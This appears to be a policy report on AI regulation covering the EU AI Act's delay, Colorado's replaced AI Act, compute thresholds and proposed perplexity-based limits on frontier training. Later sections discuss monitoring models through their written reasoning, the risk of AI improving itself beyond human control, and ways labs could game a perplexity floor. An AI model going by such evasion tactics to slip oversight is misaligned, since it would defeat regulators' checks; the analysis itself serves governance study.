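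Late standards explain the rest of the package less well, because they do not account for why a company with 600 employees should face lower fines, or why a developer should no longer have to publish its reasons for an exemption. Those changes came from a programme to cut the cost of EU rules, which the Commission had announced in February 2025, partly in response to Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weak competitiveness. According to Niestadt, small firms in the autumn 2025 consultation asked more for guidance and support tools than for changes in the law. The consultation closed on 14 October, and the Commission published its proposal 36 days later.

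The Commission's change of mind also points to pressure. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked it to pause the Act for two years, and its spokesperson publicly ruled out any pause. New evidence may have persuaded the Commission, because over the next four months the outlook for the standards worsened and member states missed their own deadline. But the standards had already missed their April deadline when the Commission refused, so it already knew about the main fault.

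The evidence that American pressure shaped the changes is weaker. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and President Trump threatened tariffs that August over other countries' digital rules. The Commission does not mention this pressure when it explains its proposal, but it would have had little reason to. American companies that sell hiring or medical software gain from the delay, but so do their European rivals. The duties on general-purpose models, which affect American laboratories most, stayed almost unchanged. The law also gave the Commission's AI Office new powers to inspect and fine companies that build products on their own models, and the new ban followed a scandal over an American chatbot.

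The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, according to its proposal and Niestadt's briefing. It estimated the savings in a staff paper and argued that the changes were technical and left "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". Under its own guidelines, it should assess a proposal's impact when it has a choice between options, and Parliament had asked for an assessment of every proposal.

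The Commission could have issued substitute specifications, started the duties on time but delayed the fines, or postponed only the requirements that most needed a standard. Legislators chose another option when they replaced the proposal's floating start with fixed dates. The Commission also wrote that it did not expect its proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the proposal altered neither the Act's scope nor its requirements. An assessment could have tested that claim by examining the effects on people evaluated using high-risk systems during the extra 16 months, and estimated how many of those systems will stay outside the rules afterwards.

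## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but kept most of their content. Colorado, which in 2024 passed the broadest AI law of any American state, also postponed its rules but then dropped most of the duties that made them demanding.

### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems it called high-risk, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, lending, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers and the companies that used these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. Because the definition included effects, a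 hiring tool could discriminate without anyone intending it, for instance by marking down career gaps, which are more common among women.

The original act required a company that used a high-risk system to run a risk management programme and to assess the system's impact at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a major change. The company also had to check every year that the system was not causing discrimination, and report any it found to the state attorney general within 90 days. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions. Developers had to explain to customers how they had tested for bias.

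"Reasonable care" is an open-ended standard, so the law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met specific requirements. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

### Two years of attempts to revise it

The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7 (The Sum & Substance, *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024 and at once asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024)). A week later, a group of trade associations wrote to him that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024)). In June, Polis, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, and the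 bill's main Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, publicly committed to revising the law.

Legislators had 20 months to revise the law before it took effect. A task force reported in February 2025 that companies and consumer advocates still firmly disagreed on several points, including the duty of care. In the last days of the spring session, Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the law, then had it withdrawn when the two sides could not agree. That August, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap. Legislators again failed to agree on a new text and moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

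In October Polis set up a working group, which in March 2026 proposed substantial changes to the law. But in late April, with the session due to end in mid-May, StateScoop reported that nobody had yet introduced a bill based on the proposal.

By then the law was also in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in April, in a complaint that describes AI systems as instruments of "free expression" (xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026)). The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argued that the law breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, and by exempting some uses of AI meant to increase diversity. Colorado could have answered that the law covered only "unlawful" effects, which other laws already prohibited, but no court has ruled on the argument.

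Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to pause the case. Under the order of 27 April (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), violations go unpunished if they occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Legislators passed one within about three weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the 2024 law was due to take effect.

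### What the replacement kept and dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision in any of the original eight areas except legal services. Its output must actually affect the outcome, whereas the 2024 law required only that it could.

Companies must tell people that they use such software, explain unfavourable decisions, let people correct wrong data, offer human review and keep records for three years. Developers must give their customers instructions and describe the software's known limits and risks. The new law does not impose a general duty of care or require risk programmes, impact assessments or yearly checks for discrimination.

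Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older laws, but the replacement changes how they apply in one way. If a biased tool leads to an unlawful decision, a court must divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the tool. A contract cannot make one of them cover the other's share, so an employer does not automatically have to pay all the damages for a tool that was already biased when the employer bought it.

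### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a Denver logistics company with 300 employees uses software to score job applications from 0 to 100 and interviews only applicants who score at least 70. A 56-year-old applicant scores 58, partly because the software misread the end date of her last job, and the company rejects her.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A notice sent to her, with the software's purpose and a contact | A notice that the company uses such software; a link near the application form is enough |
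| After the rejection | The main reasons, how the software contributed, and the types and sources of data; no deadline | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role, with more detail on request |
| The wrong date | A chance to correct it | Instructions for correcting it, but no right to correct the score itself |
| A second look | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration, if commercially reasonable |
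| Checks for bias | A risk programme, a yearly impact assessment and a yearly check by the employer | None required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation; the 60-day rule ends in 2030 |

The 2026 law defines human review better. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the decision, and look at the evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. Under the 2024 law, a quick glance by a junior recruiter might have counted. But the applicant's right to a review is weaker, because the test is now whether a review is commercially reasonable, not whether it is technically feasible. A company with 5,000 applications for 30 jobs could almost always have a person reread one, but it may claim that rereading hundreds is not commercially reasonable.

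She also loses the right to be told the main reasons for her rejection, unless the attorney general restores it. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would do so. A company would have to give specific reasons, not just cite its internal policies. It would also have to disclose any score among those reasons and identify the personal data behind it. The applicant would then learn that she scored 58 and that her employment history counted against her, and could spot the wrong date.

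Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the draft would require more of companies than the laws behind it imply. Companies might also challenge the rule on reasons in court, because the legislature removed that requirement from the law and the attorney general can only clarify and implement what remains.

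### Who would notice a biased tool

Business groups argued that the 2024 law would burden start-ups and small firms and drive AI work out of Colorado. They also pointed out that discrimination in hiring was already illegal, whether a person or a program made the choice. On this view, the duty of care mostly added paperwork. Testing for discrimination is also difficult, because many employers do not know their applicants' race or disabilities and so cannot easily compare results between groups.

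Consumer and labour groups such as Consumer Reports had opposed weakening the law. Their case rests on the fact that bias shows up in a pattern of decisions, while a rejected person sees only one. Suppose an employer's software passes 40 per cent of applicants under 40 and 20 per cent of older ones. A rejected applicant's letter would show her score and her data, but not the gap. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for that gap every year. Under the 2026 law, the applicant would have to suspect it, sue and obtain the figures from the employer.

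This is a strong objection to the replacement, though the 2024 law might have uncovered less bias than its supporters hoped. Employers would have checked their own systems, and the law kept the assessments out of public records. A company that checked carefully and found a problem would have had to report it to the official who could sue the company. The law offered a defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations, but for some a careless check would still have been safer.

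### Why legislators replaced the law

Nobody had planned how to revise the 2024 law. It contained no review clause, and the working group started only after the first postponement. Legislators acted each time because a start date was approaching. Supporters of the new law can still describe it as a planned second look, since Polis asked for changes on the day he signed the 2024 law and Rodriguez sponsored both bills. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the second bill had broad support from both parties.

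It is harder to judge whether the old text was unworkable. Its central terms were vague, and Weiser never issued rules to explain them, though he could have. Companies in the EU faced a similar problem because the standards there were late. The vagueness was a good reason to write the rules, or to postpone the law until they existed, but not by itself a reason to drop the duty of care. Legislators could also have kept the yearly check and limited it to large employers.

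Pressure better explains why the duty was removed. Trade associations had attacked the law since before Polis signed it, and they could wait, because legislators preferred another delay to a law that the governor himself disliked. In December 2025, after the working group had begun but before it reported, President Trump singled out Colorado's law in an executive order against state AI laws. The order may have influenced the proposal. The lawsuits came after the proposal, so at most they explain why legislators finally hurried, and the end of the session is enough to explain that.

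The federal campaign also continued after Colorado's legislature voted to repeal its ban on algorithmic discrimination. Two months after the vote, in July 2026, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* reported on a new federal proposal that specifically mentioned the ban.

Delaying a law and then repealing it gives companies a reason to put off preparing for the next one, an effect that neither side took into account. A company that built a risk programme in 2025 to be ready for February 2026 spent money on a duty that never applied in practice, while a company that did nothing avoided the expense. Many firms in Indonesia had likewise ignored a data localization deadline and then saw the government narrow the rule. Companies that remember this will start preparing later, so they will be more likely to miss the next deadline and ask for another delay.

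### Evidence about a law that nobody enforced

No court or regulator ever applied the 2024 law, so nobody can know how much discrimination it would have prevented or how much it would have cost. Legislators could draw on predictions from interested parties and experience with similar laws.

One of those laws was Colorado's own, which has prohibited insurers since 2021 from using outside data and algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly. The state's insurance regulator has required life insurers to manage and document that risk since 2023. Both AI laws treat insurers under these rules as compliant. Legislators could therefore have asked insurers what they had spent and whether they had found any bias.

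Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had students check the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. Colorado will have the same problem, because an employer that considers a score too minor to affect its decisions will not tell applicants about it.

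The 2024 law's duties formally began on 30 June 2026, because its replacement takes effect only on 1 January 2027. But Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce them, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Those six months cannot show what the law would have achieved, but researchers could use them to measure how many companies comply without any threat of punishment. The law required companies to post a public statement on their websites, and researchers could count these statements the way Wright's team did.

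The new law will not produce much evidence either. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office brought and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation. The reports need not cover how many people asked for human review or how often a reviewer changed the decision, which would show whether the central right works. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the 60-day rule, and that subsection expires on 1 January 2030. The attorney general will therefore have to file two reports, and neither will cover what happens once companies no longer get 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it needs two fifths of a full-time employee.

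### The rules and the lawsuit at the end of 2026

The Colorado attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. His office took comments on the August draft and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules will also cover a separate 2026 chatbot law, which among other things protects minors and requires operators to have a procedure for users at risk of suicide.

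xAI's case was still open in October, with enforcement suspended, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Under the April order, the company has 28 days after the final rules to ask the court to block the new law. The legislature has meanwhile removed both provisions that the Justice Department attacked. xAI may also struggle to show that the replacement harms it. The law exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for decisions of this kind and its terms of use forbid them.

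If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to file, and companies cannot be penalized until two weeks after the judge rules. The new law will therefore begin without enforcement, as the old one did. By then Jena Griswold, elected in November (Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*), will have succeeded Weiser. She will have to defend the law in court and decide how strictly to apply it.

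## Numerical triggers for AI rules

Colorado's legislature had to pass two more acts to postpone and then replace its AI law. A numerical trigger can change who must follow a law without another vote, either by imposing duties or by lifting them. It can also require regulators to revise a rule. For example, the Commission must adjust the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users when the EU's population changes by a set amount. Most AI laws with numerical triggers use a compute threshold, so extra legal duties apply when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation.

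### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

The AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Because a model's capability is hard to establish before testing, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The count covers later stages of training as well as the first.

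A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it can justify doing so, for instance by the model's test results or number of business users. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

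The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for an extension, but neither can substitute a different number. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends changing compute limits through such secondary rules. It also criticizes the AI Act for allowing only its annexes to change this way, but that is wrong for this threshold, which is in an article of the Act.

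### California and South Korea

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations but mostly requires disclosure. It has applied since 1 January 2026.

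SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $100 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027 must publish the release report from the start and the framework from 2028. If its revenue then falls to $400 million, the framework and summary requirements end the following year.

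California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions that contain these thresholds. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department cannot change a threshold itself, and the legislature need not respond.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the number to a government decree.

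| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| Other conditions | None, and the Commission can designate models below the line | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The model must also meet tests of technology and risk |
| Who can move the line | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, with yearly official advice | The government, by decree |

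New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 operations but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would attach a stronger consequence to the same threshold. It would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That requirement would protect against a secretary who wants to exempt a favoured company, but it would also make the threshold nearly as hard to change as any other part of the statute.

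### What a fixed line covers over time

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. The first was GPT-4, from March 2023, and companies announced about two a month during 2024. In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that there would be 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26.

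| | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| June 2025 | More than 30 | A few |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The low forecast implies about 21 new models a year from mid-2025, close to the 2024 rate, and the high forecast implies about 79. If the Commission does not change the threshold, a rule meant for the most advanced models will cover well over a hundred models across most of the forecast range, many of them far behind the leading ones.

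Raising the threshold tenfold in June 2025 would have left only a few of the 30 models above it. At the end of 2028, the same increase would put roughly half of the models below the threshold and probably leave more than 45 above it. The Commission would therefore need to raise the threshold again after a few years.

A higher threshold would also miss more of the models the law is meant to cover. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in basic text prediction halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a mid-2024 model trained with 10^25 operations two years later with about 1.25 × 10^24. The newer model would fall well below the threshold despite being as capable as one the law had presumed dangerous. Raising the threshold relieves ordinary developers, but only the Commission's power to designate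 models can bring this one under the rules, and California has no such power.

Legislators could avoid repeated updates by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a company could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its rivals were training. The rule could also exempt a model because someone else had trained a bigger one, even though the model was no safer than before.

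### Why computation says less about ability

Companies build a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the same amount of computation produces different gains in ability at different stages. The EU and Californian counts add the stages together, which hides this difference.

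*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but rated 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a measure of overall ability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The leading models have improved by about 16.6 points a year on the index, so the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

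*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the limit of what developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone, and expects oversight to become more diffuse and complex beyond it. It recommends more transparency and controls at other technical bottlenecks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning after the scaling of pretraining stalled. If the method is as inefficient as the title claims, further gains will add heavily to the training compute that a threshold counts. A compute threshold would then still cover most of the leading companies, but it would be a poor guide to which of their models is the most dangerous.

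### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

Some AI companies now want limits tied to a measured result, perplexity, instead of computation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the loss, so a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum score.

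*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued on 22 November for comparing developers by this measure and published OpenAI's scores, even though they show competitors where it stands. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities as the loss enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to the tools that now monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

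Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Limits on how far AI may exceed people should evolve, and a lab that wants to pass the next threshold should first show that its safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, took this as saying that "there are no limits". That is a fair criticism of the text, which contains no number, but it is too harsh on the idea, since a limit that moves only when a lab shows its safeguards are sufficient would still restrain the lab.

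Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. He said a limit on loss would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

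OpenAI's published history supports the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which favours tracking the measure, observes that scores barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. If labs had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it would have covered GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, but probably not GPT-5.2. Yet by the time of GPT-5.2, models had gone from writing short passages of code to completing whole software tasks.

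### Who does the measuring

A developer counts its own training operations, but outsiders can estimate the total from the number of chips and the length of the run, and a regulator with legal powers could compare it with a data centre's records. Perplexity is harder to check, because the inspector needs the version of the model from before reinforcement learning and a text that was not in its training data. OpenAI tested its models on a test set drawn from its own code, which it could not easily share with competitors.

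Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, and the second looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it is, since the total loss can be divided by the length of the text instead. But the labs would have to agree on the adjustment before anyone could enforce a common limit.

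Access to evidence remains the larger difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers cannot check the reasoning. A public limit that depended on such evidence would have the same weakness.

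Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other indicators: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. These indicators are more closely related than perplexity to the danger that worries both labs, AI that improves itself without human control. But they also depend more on definitions that only an insider can apply, such as what counts as research done by AI.

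A threshold that a company both writes and assesses is weaker still. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had by then dismantled the team that assessed whether models reached such thresholds. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and OpenAI has since announced new safety procedures. But a company can keep a threshold in its policy and remove the people who would notice a model crossing it. A law can prevent that by naming an outside assessor.

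### How an indicator decays

A measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Perplexity has tracked ability well partly because labs wanted it low, but if a rule set a limit on perplexity, some labs would want it to look high.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity floor, which is to train a model never to write the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would never reach the floor, however capable it was otherwise. An inspector would spot that trick, but a lab could more subtly worsen the model's predictions on material that matters little to customers. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game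 than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number.

Inspectors could make the limit harder to game by using secret test texts from many fields and replacing them often. A lab could still obey the limit and improve its models in other ways. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much by modelling ability from perplexity and release date for 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, against 13.3 points a year for the best open models. On these figures, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

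The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov warns that it may not apply to the leading closed models. A strict limit would also lead labs to move people and computing power from pretraining to whatever the limit did not cover, so the slowdown would probably be smaller than estimated.

Labs could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Once the limit ended, they could apply all of those methods at once, and model capabilities might jump further than in any single step without the limit. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post prefers limits on computing power for this reason, since they would slow research as well as the finished models. This is a good argument against a limit on pretraining scores alone. It is weaker against a compute threshold like the EU's, which adds duties for developers but does not stop anyone from training a model.

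### When a trigger misfires

The scores that OpenAI published in November can be used to test how a trigger might behave. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the results of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

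If a law had required a regulator to reopen its safety rules whenever loss fell at three times the earlier rate, that trigger would have been met in 2026. A trigger tied to measured ability would not have been, because two indices of ability show no matching change in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning.

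There are also more ordinary explanations for the sudden fall. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall was the result of a company catching up, and it gives little evidence about AI speeding up its own development. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports a concern that the break might be a measurement artefact, since OpenAI's test set was small, but expresses doubt about this.

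A catch-up by human researchers would be a false alarm if legislators wanted the trigger to show when AI had begun to accelerate its own development. If they wanted it to show when models were becoming much more capable, the cause would not matter, and the regulator would be right to look again. A law should therefore state a trigger's purpose along with its number, so that officials know what to investigate when it is reached.

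The harm from a mistake depends on what the trigger requires a company to do. A company that the EU wrongly presumes to have a dangerous model can contest the presumption, and in the meantime it has to assess risks that turn out to be small. A company that had to stop training would lose far more, especially if its competitors ignored the limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause of its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". Failing to catch a dangerous model could do more harm than either mistake, if it let a lab train a model that people could not control.

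Sending in inspectors or reopening a rule is much less disruptive than halting a training run, so legislators could set different standards of proof for them. A single indicator, even a noisy one, could be enough for an inspection or a review of the rule. To halt a training run, a regulator could need several indicators that a lab cannot easily push in the same direction, such as computation, secret ability tests and perplexity. Inspectors would sometimes find nothing wrong, but a lab would have to distort several measures at once to avoid a halt.
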